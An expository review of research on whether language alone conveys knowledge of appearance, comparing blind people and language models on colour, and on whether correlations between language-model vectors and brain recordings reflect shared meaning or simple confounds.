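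Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, as other fish do. Sharks do have scales, but most sighted people answered "skin" because the scales are too fine to see easily. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. This kind of inference works poorly for colour, because knowing that something is a bird does not tell you whether it is white like a swan or black like a crow.

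Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which blind people who knew that bananas are yellow still relied on colour less than sighted people did when judging how similar objects were. LLaMA3-70B's odd-one-out choices were weakest on colour, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacked facts about colour.

### White elephants and black sheep

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) argued in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* that Kim and colleagues had dismissed language too quickly. Using word vectors trained to predict neighbouring words, they measured, for example, whether "shark" lay closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The vectors partly reproduced blind and sighted people's judgements of shape, texture and colour, though they contained much less about colour than about shape. They also reflected which animals are biologically related. If blind people infer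 that an ostrich has feathers because it is a bird, they still have to learn that it is a bird, and they could learn that from word statistics.

In their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) agreed that language is a key source of knowledge about appearance but denied that blind people acquire this knowledge by tracking which words occur together. Blind and sighted people resembled each other more than either group resembled the word vectors, which also produced errors that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish.

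A second letter, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), challenged the assumption that people mention typical colours. In film and television subtitles, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one for 23 of the 30 animals. One example is "white elephant". People seldom mention that an elephant is grey because everybody knows it. Blind people might therefore be learning from descriptions after all and being misled by them.

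But Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) pointed out in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* that blind participants named typical colours more often than untypical ones. They suggest that listeners interpret what they hear, so someone who hears "black sheep" or "Red Lion Hotel" does not conclude that sheep are usually black or lions red.

This is a good objection to learning by counting which words occur together, but a weaker one to next-token prediction in a large model. Such a model computes different vectors for "elephant" in a joke about a useless gift and in a zoology textbook, so it could learn to treat the two differently. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 labels aardvarks brown and axolotls pink, which suggests that it has largely overcome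 the white elephant problem. Some smaller models still seem to follow raw frequency and label bananas green.

Van Paridon and colleagues traced how word vectors pick up associations such as blue with cold. They drew a line from "cold" to "hot" through the vectors, much as Xu and colleagues did from "ant" to "whale", and measured where each colour fell. Vectors trained on fiction predicted people's ratings best. When a colour was one standard deviation further along a line, sighted people rated it 0.68 standard deviations higher and blind people rated it 0.46 higher.

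Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the adjectives made little difference. The researchers then asked students to name things that fit both words, such as something red and fast, and deleted the sentences containing their answers. After that, the vectors predicted people's ratings much less well. Some of the drop may come from training on less text, but the result suggests that the vectors link "red" with "hot" largely because both words occur with the names of things that are red and hot, such as fire. Latent semantic analysis connected "gears" with "brakes" through "cars" in the same way.

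### Why two bananas match

Blind people can be wrong about an object's colour and still understand how colour works. In one study that Hauptman and colleagues describe, all the sighted participants but only half of the blind ones called bananas yellow. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, a 2021 study by Kim and colleagues, blind and sighted participants named a common colour for various objects and judged how likely two of the same kind, picked at random, were to be the same colour. Trott recounts in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that both groups judged two bananas or two fire engines more likely to match than two pairs of trousers. The groups also made similar judgements about invented objects, whose colours nobody could have told them.

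Blind and sighted people also gave similar explanations. Both groups said that the polar bear's colour suits the Arctic. Nearly all sighted people said that white fur hides the bear in snow, while some blind people said that polar bears are black to absorb heat. Polar bears' fur is not black, but the explanation is sensible, and the skin under the fur is black.

Hauptman and colleagues looked for the same reasoning in judgements of how many colours an object has, which people rarely discuss. They asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults about 60 manufactured objects, in pairs of similar shape such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups estimated more colours for objects that benefit from being colourful, and blind people often explained this by the maker's purpose, such as attracting children. On average, an individual's estimates correlated with those of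 a sighted comparison group at 0.59 if the person was blind and 0.72 if the person was sighted.

Brain scans suggest that sighted people store knowledge of colours in two ways. *Two forms of knowledge representations in the human brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared sighted people with people who were blind from birth or early life. Some brain regions supported knowledge of objects' colours only in the sighted, while one region, in the left anterior temporal lobe, supported it in both groups. So part of what sighted people know about the colour of a rose may be stored in a form that does not depend on seeing, and a text-only model's knowledge might resemble that part.

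### Colour in language models

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared text-only models' vectors for colour words with a standard colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. The arrangement of the vectors matched that of the colours to a significant degree. Vectors based on simple word co-occurrence matched to some extent, and those from language models matched more closely. Warm colours matched better than cool ones on average. The models included BERT, which learns by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so the result is evidence about learning from text in general more than about next-token prediction.

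In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues extended the comparison by asking GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudnesses, consonants, tastes and timbres. The ratings correlated with people's in all six cases, and the colour ratings reproduced the colour wheel. GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained on images, was not consistently better on colour. The models received the colours as codes such as FF0000, in which pairs of digits give the amounts of red, green and blue. A program could calculate much of the colour wheel from these codes, so the results for taste and timbre are in some ways more impressive, although those matches were weaker.

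A high correlation could still miss a mismatch, because the researcher tells the computer which of the model's colours corresponds to which of the person's. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) took similarity judgements of 93 colours from people and from GPT models, then had a program find the best match without labels, using only the distances between colours, as other researchers have done with words and pictures. GPT-4's arrangement matched that of people with normal colour vision very well, and GPT-3.5's matched less well. Few of the 93 colours have everyday names, so the concern about codes probably applies here too.

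More recent studies of how models use colour have had mixed results. Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 their question about the number of colours. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. For differences within pairs, such as the fairy tale book minus the manual, its estimates correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not reliably with those of sighted people (0.23). Its estimate for scrapbooking tape was far higher than either group's. When asked about manuals, it wrote that most of those it had "seen" had a base colour and black text, although it had seen none. The researchers describe this GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text. The version they used accepted only text, but images may still have influenced its training.

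Another experiment, summarised in the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*, compared ChatGPT with painters, colour-blind people and people who see colour normally. ChatGPT consistently linked the same colours with the same abstract words, but often failed when asked to explain a new metaphor, such as "a very pink party", or to reverse its own associations. Painters gave the explanations richest in visual detail. Colour-blind people's associations were very similar to those of people with normal colour vision, which the researchers take as a sign that seeing colour isn't strictly necessary. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because most colour-blind people see colours and only confuse some of them. Stanford (2025) identifies the model as GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so current models may not fail in the same way.

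### Swapping red and green

*Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024) cites results like those of Marjieh and colleagues as evidence that text is "sufficient to give LLMs an understanding of the basic sensory inputs". The inverted spectrum, a thought experiment that goes back to Locke, shows why a matching arrangement of colours may not be enough for such an understanding.

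Suppose red things look to Nora the way green things look to everyone else, and vice versa. She grew up among English speakers, so she calls tomatoes red and grass green.

| Thing | Word that everyone uses | How it looks to most people | How it looks to Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Red | Red | Green |
| Orange | Orange | Orange | Yellow-green |
| Lemon | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Grass | Green | Green | Red |

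On the colour wheel that graphics programs use, red is at 0°, yellow at 60° and green at 120°. If a thing's colour is at angle $h$ for most people, for Nora it is at $120 - h$. For any two things,

$$|(120 - h_1) - (120 - h_2)| = |h_1 - h_2|$$

so every distance between colours is the same for Nora as for everyone else. Red is 30° from orange for them, and the colours she sees in their place, green and yellow-green, are also 30° apart. Representational similarity analysis would give a perfect score. Nora would write the same sentences about tomatoes as other people do, so a model trained on her writing could not learn which way she sees them.

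Real colours are less symmetrical than this wheel. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone who saw the two swapped would judge lightness differently from other people. Kawakita and colleagues' program relied on such irregularities, since a perfectly symmetrical arrangement would have allowed several equally good matches. A complete inversion that nobody could detect may therefore be impossible for human colour vision, but the argument doesn't need one. A printed table of the distances among the 93 colours has the same irregular arrangement, and nobody would say that the table contains what red looks like.

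Xie and Alanwar (2026) make a similar point in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, using an example from Wittgenstein. In it, everyone has a box that only they can look into, and everyone calls the contents a beetle. People can use the word in conversation whether or not their boxes contain the same thing. In Xie and Alanwar's view, text records how words relate to one another, while each person's senses supply what the words stand for in that person's mind.

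Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, deny that any such private content exists. On this view, the way red looks consists entirely of relations. Red resembles orange, stands out against leaves, attracts attention, and is what people see when certain light reaches their eyes. If Nora matched everyone else in all these respects, there would be no further fact about how tomatoes look to her.

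Even so, a text-only model would have only some of these relations, because light never reaches it. What it lacked would be abilities. David Lewis gave a similar answer to Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. Lewis argued that when Mary first sees red, she gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine it, rather than learning a new fact. Both sides can therefore agree that a text-only model lacks part of the concept *red*. They disagree about whether a camera and the right training could supply everything missing, or whether some felt quality might still be absent.

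### What blind people have besides words

Blind people's knowledge of colour shows that a learner can acquire it without sight, but not that text alone is enough. Trott cautions that this evidence does not make blind people and language models comparable. A blind person who learns that red is hot and blue is cold has felt heat and cold. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) report in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from early life judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, though less strongly. The blind participants may have learned this link from language, but they know what "heavier" means from lifting things.

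A blind person's body also helps them learn everything about a lemon except its colour. Locke thought that a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, because they already knew shapes by touch. This might partly explain why Kim and colleagues' blind participants did better on shape than on colour. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people asked to mime words gestured as often as sighted people for objects that can be handled, but less often for animals and for objects that can't be handled.

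Blind people also talk with others about things that are present. When Kelli heard that her dog was golden, she could stroke the dog. A blind adult who wonders whether a shirt matches a pair of trousers can hand both to a friend and ask. The friend's answer depends on those particular clothes, and the blind person can act on it. A base model receives only records of other people's conversations and cannot ask about anything.

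On the other hand, the model has far more language to learn from. Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person has encountered between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, a thousand to a hundred thousand times fewer than a large language model trains on. Hauptman and colleagues suggest that models may therefore be able to rely on memorised descriptions where people have to infer. For example, GPT-4 could have learned the colour of axolotls simply because enough people wrote it down.

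## Does a match with brain activity show shared meaning?

Researchers can record people's brain activity as they read or listen, then test whether a language model's vectors for the same text predict it. In the early 2020s, several teams found that the vectors predicted it very well, and some concluded that brains and language models process language in similar ways. Researchers later reanalyzed the data and traced much of the match to simpler causes, such as sentence length.

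### From a story to a score

fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag several seconds behind the activity of neurons. It shows fairly precisely where something happens, but not when. A scanner may take one image every two seconds, and a listener hears several words in that time. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that neurons produce, using sensors around the head. It follows activity millisecond by millisecond but locates it less precisely. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of the brain itself. Its signals are much clearer, but the volunteers are people, usually with severe epilepsy, who need the electrodes for medical reasons.

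To compare a language model with such recordings, researchers fit an encoding model on most of a text and test it on the rest. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Because one fMRI image covers several words, researchers have to combine the language model's vectors for those words, for example by adding them up or keeping only the last. They usually repeat the procedure for every layer and report the best score.

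Many researchers then divide the score by the noise ceiling. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, estimated a ceiling of 0.32 for fMRI recordings of people reading sentences. With that ceiling, a model could have a perfect score of 1 after the division and still leave about 90% of the variation in the recordings unexplained.

### The claims of 2021 and 2022

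In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. Ten people read short passages one sentence at a time in an fMRI scanner, five people with ECoG electrodes read 52 separate sentences, and five people listened to stories in a scanner. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, did best overall and reached the noise ceiling on the passages. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the recordings better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Networks of the GPT-2 type did well even before training, when their weights were random, which suggested that their design alone made them somewhat brain-like.

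The following year, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for prediction more directly. They first asked 50 people to guess each next word of a 30-minute podcast. People guessed 28% of the words correctly, and the words they guessed most often were mostly the ones to which GPT-2 gave a high probability (correlation 0.79). Then nine patients with electrodes listened to the same podcast without being asked to guess.

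Goldstein and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each moment before and after a word began, predicting brain activity from the word's GloVe vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs. The predictions were best 150–200 milliseconds after the word began, but they were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the listener heard it. When GPT-2's guess was wrong, the activity before the word matched the guessed word and the activity afterwards matched the real one. They concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, continually predicts the next word.

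### Neighbouring sentences give the answer away

Schrimpf and colleagues chose their test sentences at random, so the regression might train on the first, third and fourth sentences of a passage and be tested on the second. Brain recordings drift slowly, so sentences close together in time have similar readings whatever they are about. Suppose the readings at one site are 5.0, 5.2, 5.1 and 4.9 for one passage, and 3.0, 3.1, 2.8 and 3.1 for another. Averaging the other three readings in each passage gives guesses of 5.0 and about 3.0 for the second, close to the true values of 5.2 and 3.1, without using any information about what the sentences mean.

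Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a program that gives similar vectors to sentences in the same passage and unrelated vectors to sentences in different passages. The program uses none of the words in the sentences. When the test sentences were chosen at random, it predicted the fMRI responses to the passages better than GPT2-XL did.

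Holding out whole passages for testing fixes this. The wordless program then scores zero, because its vectors for a new passage have nothing in common with those it trained on. GPT2-XL's score drops but stays well above zero. Its middle layers now match brain activity best, whereas its early and late layers did with random test sentences.

Largely the same team extended the analysis to all three sets of recordings and 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). In the original comparison, GPT-type models, which read only from left to right, had predicted brain activity better than BERT-type models, which also use the words that follow. The team found no consistent advantage once they held out whole passages for testing and combined the words' vectors in the way that suited each model best. They also no longer found a correlation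 between predicting text well and predicting brain activity well among models whose vectors depend on context. The correlation remained only when they included simple word vectors such as GloVe's, which do worse at both.

### Sentence length, position and word rate

Holding out whole passages does not remove every simple explanation. In the reading experiment, each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds regardless of length, so the volunteers had to read long sentences faster. Sentences at the start of a passage may also produce different activity from those at the end. Hadidi and colleagues therefore tried to predict the recordings from only the text's position and word count. Their predictions were as accurate as GloVe's on the passages, rivalled the language models' on the ECoG sentences, and were more accurate than the language models' on the stories.

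To measure how much of a language model's success such simple features could explain, they calculated

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}$$

where each $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the recordings that a set of features explains. If the language model explains 10%, the simple features explain 9%, and both together explain 10.5%, then $\Omega$ is 1 − 1.5/10, or 85%. The language model's own contribution is the remaining 15% of its score.

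Position, word count and GloVe vectors together accounted for more than 85% of GPT2-XL's score for predicting brain activity on the passages. Position and word count alone accounted for more than 80% of its score on the ECoG sentences and nearly 100% on the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved the predictions at 3.4% of the fMRI sites for the passages and 4.7% of the ECoG electrodes.

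The same features explain why untrained networks had done so well. They accounted for more than 98% of untrained GPT2-XL's score on all three sets of recordings. Feghhi and colleagues worked out how a network with random weights can contain this information. Its first layer applies a function that tends to increase the numbers in each word's vector, so the sum of a sentence's vectors grows with the number of words. GPT-2 also adds a separate vector for each position in the text, so sentences in the same place in their passages have similar sums.

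However, even when $\Omega$ is high, the explained part may still relate to meaning, because the formula assigns to the simple features everything they share with the other set. In the ECoG recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the researchers who collected the data interpreted this as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts words would predict the rise equally well. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

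### Which results survive

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase (2025) publicly reviewed a 2025 draft of the critique in *Open reviews*. He agreed that random test sentences had undermined central results of the 2021 study, but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. He listed research groups that had always held out continuous stretches of text. He is not a neutral judge, because he worked on Goldstein and colleagues' paper, and he described his list as biased towards work he knew. But the final version of the critique supports him, since Hadidi and colleagues found randomly chosen test items in only one of the 28 studies that used other recordings.

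Nastase also pointed out that the three sets of recordings were small and unusual. The correlation between how well a model predicts text and how well it predicts brain activity had appeared in much larger sets, including fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95. Hadidi and colleagues accept that studies with more data and longer, more natural stories often find it. They also note an exception found by Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King, who had found the correlation in those larger recordings. Late in training, a model can keep getting better at predicting text without matching the brain any better.

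So better predictors of text probably do match the brain better in some conditions, but the cause is unclear. Larger models predict better, but they also have longer vectors, which give the regression more variables to fit the brain data with. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found mixed results on whether larger models match better. Several studies reported that they do, but one compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and found that the advantage shrank or even reversed. The review concludes that the evidence favours the hypothesis that models and brains are converging on one representation of the world. But Hadidi and colleagues criticise two of the studies it relies on for using random test items, including one that reported a 6% better match after models were tuned to follow instructions.

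One 2021 result did hold up on the original recordings. Models whose vectors depend on context scored higher than static GloVe word vectors on all three sets, even with whole passages held out. But such models, unlike GloVe, can represent position and word count, so the higher scores may not come from meaning.

### Does the brain announce the next word?

Goldstein and colleagues held out continuous stretches of text, so the leak between neighbouring sentences does not affect their result. But the result could also come from brain activity that reflects only the earlier words. In the podcast, a photographer throws down some cookies to attract monkeys, and GPT-2 gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82 at the right point. Brain activity that reflects the earlier words, about cookies and cameras, is therefore also statistically related to "monkeys". A regression could pick up this relation even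 if the listener's brain had not yet represented a monkey. The match with GPT-2's wrong guesses does not rule this out, because GPT-2 computes those guesses from the earlier words too.

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested the explanation on the same ECoG recordings and on MEG from people who had listened to about ten hours of stories. They found the early signal in both. It remained after they removed the part of each word's vector that could be predicted from the previous eight words, so similarity between neighbouring vectors does not fully explain it.

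They then took the regression that worked best, about 300 milliseconds after a word began, and applied it to the activity before the word. If the brain had already activated its representation of "monkeys", the regression should have worked there too. It worked only in a short window just before the word, which could account for at most 400 milliseconds of a signal that lasted about a second. Adding the next word's vector to the regression helped only after the listener had heard that word, whereas adding the previous word's vector helped throughout.

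Azizpour and colleagues conclude that the early signal does not come from the brain activating the next word in advance. They cite a 2025 study by Schönmann and colleagues that found similar patterns when a regression predicted the sound of the speech instead of brain activity. No prediction takes place in a sound recording, so the pattern in the sound must come from regularities in speech.

People may still predict upcoming words. They read predictable words faster, and the brain might represent an expected word differently from a word it has heard. But the recordings are weak evidence that the brain predicts words the way GPT-2 does.

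### Three tests from 2026

Three studies examined the match between language models and brain activity. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared contextual with static vectors in three languages. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) required a model to pass a series of strict tests together. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) deliberately reduced the match and measured what else the models lost.

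| Study | Recordings | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | fMRI of 112 people hearing *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French | FastText and BERT-type models, with GPT-2 and Mistral for some checks | FastText did as well as or better than multilingual BERT in all three languages |
| Jia | ECoG, MEG and similar recordings from 30 people | Six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion weights | None of 146 comparisons passed |
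| Merlin and Toneva | fMRI of 14 people reading a *Harry Potter* chapter or stories from a radio show | BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion weights | Models that had lost the match did worse across more than 200 language tests |

FastText ignores context, so its success suggests that much of the match depends on which words people hear, not on how the words combine. The scores were also low. Multilingual BERT's average correlation did not exceed 0.038 in any of the brain's large networks. Context still added something. In English, BERT's last layer explained activity that its context-free input vectors did not in 46 of 416 brain areas, and the reverse was true in none. Yang and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of context, since they gave BERT only one sentence at a time, about 15 words. They also point out that *The Little Prince* has a simple plot and simple grammar.

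Jia's tests were much stricter. A model's vectors had to predict brain activity better than basic information about the text did, and better than decoys such as random vectors of the same length or the model's own vectors shifted in time. The vectors also had to reproduce the pattern of relations among recording sites. Removing one kind of information, such as where clauses end, had to worsen the matching predictions more than the others. Finally, the match with brain activity had to be nearly as close as the agreement between one brain recording and another.

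Jia also ran cases that should succeed, to check that the test could be passed. In one collection, a second recording of the same brain replaced the model and passed the test of relations among sites. In another, a comparison between different people listening to a podcast failed. A test that does not detect the similarity between two human listeners might well miss a similarity between a listener and a model. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the first stage had a positive raw correlation, whereas Azizpour and colleagues found positive scores at nearly all sites with the same kinds of recording. Jia's result is therefore more useful for judging how much evidence a strong claim would need than for judging whether the match exists.

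Merlin and Toneva tested whether the match affects what a model can do. They continued training each model on the text that the volunteers had read. One part of the loss rewarded predicting the text, and another rewarded vectors from which a regression could *not* predict the volunteers' brain activity. For comparison, they trained other copies in the same way but scrambled the order of the brain images, so there was no real link between text and brain to remove. They then trained probes on both sets of models to test grammar, meaning, reasoning and more.

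The models that no longer matched brain activity won fewer of these comparisons, although they predicted the text about as well. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance on *Harry Potter* and was inconsistent on the radio stories. Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs to match brain activity to keep its linguistic skill.

The data fit equally well with a weaker conclusion, that the vectors and the brain share information about grammar. People's brains respond to nouns, verbs and clause boundaries, so removing everything in the vectors that predicts brain activity also removes information about these features, and probes that need it do worse. A better control would have removed an equal amount of some other information about the text. In the reverse experiment, models trained to match the brain more closely did better on the language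 tests than the scrambled copies, but in some settings they did worse than the original models.

### What two systems can share without working alike

A brain and a language model both respond to the same text, and a brain score shows only that some information about the text is present in both. It doesn't show which information, or that the two process the text in the same way. Similarly, the number of people wearing coats on a street and the height of the mercury in a thermometer both depend on the temperature, so a regression can predict one from the other, although coats and thermometers have no mechanism in common.

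Parra compared text-trained models with three networks of a similar design that had learned to fill gaps in protein sequences. Given English sentences, the protein networks scored 0.03 or less, while the weakest text-trained model scored 0.23. So neither the design of these networks nor their type of training objective is enough, and a good match requires training on language. The result does not show what the models must learn from language, because even a model that had learned only which English words are common would have an advantage over one trained on proteins. The recordings, of six people reading 243 sentences, come from the same collection as the passages for which position and word count predict brain activity so well.

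The match also seems to depend on something that models learn early. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models through training in a study from the 2025 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing. According to the magazine Foom, the models' correlation with the brain's language areas peaked relatively early, while the models kept improving at their tasks. If the correlation measured understanding in general, it should have kept rising too.

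Information about individual words is the best candidate for what language models and the brain share. Models learn it early, and static word vectors, which contain it, produce much of the match on their own. Word meaning is probably part of this information, because GloVe and FastText place words with similar uses close together. But critics found that position and word count accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained on the fMRI passages.

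A single score cannot separate these possibilities, but researchers can also look at which features of a model produce the match. *Back to the Feature* describes using sparse autoencoders to split the model's vectors into separate features before comparing them with ECoG recordings of brain activity. Different features matched different brain regions, and the features that mattered before a word began differed from those that mattered afterwards. Researchers could check whether the features that match the brain concern sourness, fruit, or merely the end of a sentence.

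### A network for language, and concepts elsewhere

Much of this research looks only at the brain's language network, a set of areas mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond when people read or hear sentences. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have found that these areas do not respond when people work with numbers, make sense of actions or think about what others believe, as long as the task does not use words. Lupyan et al. write that, on one view, this is evidence that language plays a limited role in human thought.

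If that view is right, even a perfect match between a model and the language network would show little about whether the model has concepts like ours. A person's knowledge that lemons are sour, that they roll, and that someone cooking fish might want one would lie mostly in other brain areas. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) mentions a possible second network, close to the language areas, that responds more to sentences that make sense than to scrambled or incoherent ones. That network would be a better place to look for shared meaning.

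The language network may also resemble a language model in ways that do not involve understanding. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) notes that the network is sensitive to which words tend to occur together, and argues that its match with models shows that the two represent language in at least partly similar ways. A speaker needs to know which words occur together to notice that "strong tea" sounds right and "powerful tea" does not, but this is knowledge about word use rather than about tea.

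However, the match extends beyond the language network. Yang and colleagues scanned the whole brain and found their highest average scores in the default mode network, which helps people follow stories and connect events over time. Nastase criticised the 2021 study and its reanalysis for leaving such areas out. The 2021 study's method of finding language areas picks sites that respond strongly to any sentence, and these might not be the sites that best distinguish one meaning from another. Earlier research also found that vectors from written descriptions predict activity in the visual cortex when people look at photographs. Models therefore contain some information relevant to areas outside the language network, although the same doubts about what the score measures apply there.

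### Where models and brains come apart

Sentences for which a model predicts brain activity badly could show what its vectors lack. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used MEG recordings of people reading *Harry Potter* and of one person listening to stories. They predicted the response to each word from GPT2-XL's vectors, tested the predictions on continuous stretches of held-out text, and ranked the sentences by prediction error.

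The researchers could not easily spot a pattern, so they gave GPT-3 samples of the best- and worst-predicted sentences and asked it to suggest how the two groups differed. A second model checked the suggestions on other sentences. The top suggestions concerned emotions and relations between people, and physical interaction with the surroundings. Ten people then judged pairs of sentences and tended to agree that these suggestions fitted the badly predicted sentences better.

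These are plausible gaps for a text-only model, because people learn how objects behave largely by handling them. But GPT2-XL dates from 2019, and later models do far better on both subjects. To test whether missing knowledge was the cause, Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of GPT2-XL on multiple-choice questions about people's feelings and social situations, and another on multiple-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, taken from a website of do-it-yourself instructions.

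The copies given social or physical training both predicted brain activity better than the original model between about 50 and 300 milliseconds after a word appeared, when readers process its meaning. At other times, the copy trained on physical tasks did worse at almost every sensor. Social training helped more with words that raters had marked as social, and physical training with physical ones, so the gain was not just a general effect of extra training.

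All the questions and answers were text, so writing contains some of the social and physical knowledge that GPT2-XL lacked. The model had not learned it from next-token prediction, or not in a usable form. Other parts of the gap may have nothing to do with knowledge. Someone reading about a frightening chase may become frightened, and MEG records the brain activity from that fear along with the activity from understanding the words. A model could represent everything the passage means and still fail to predict that part of the signal.
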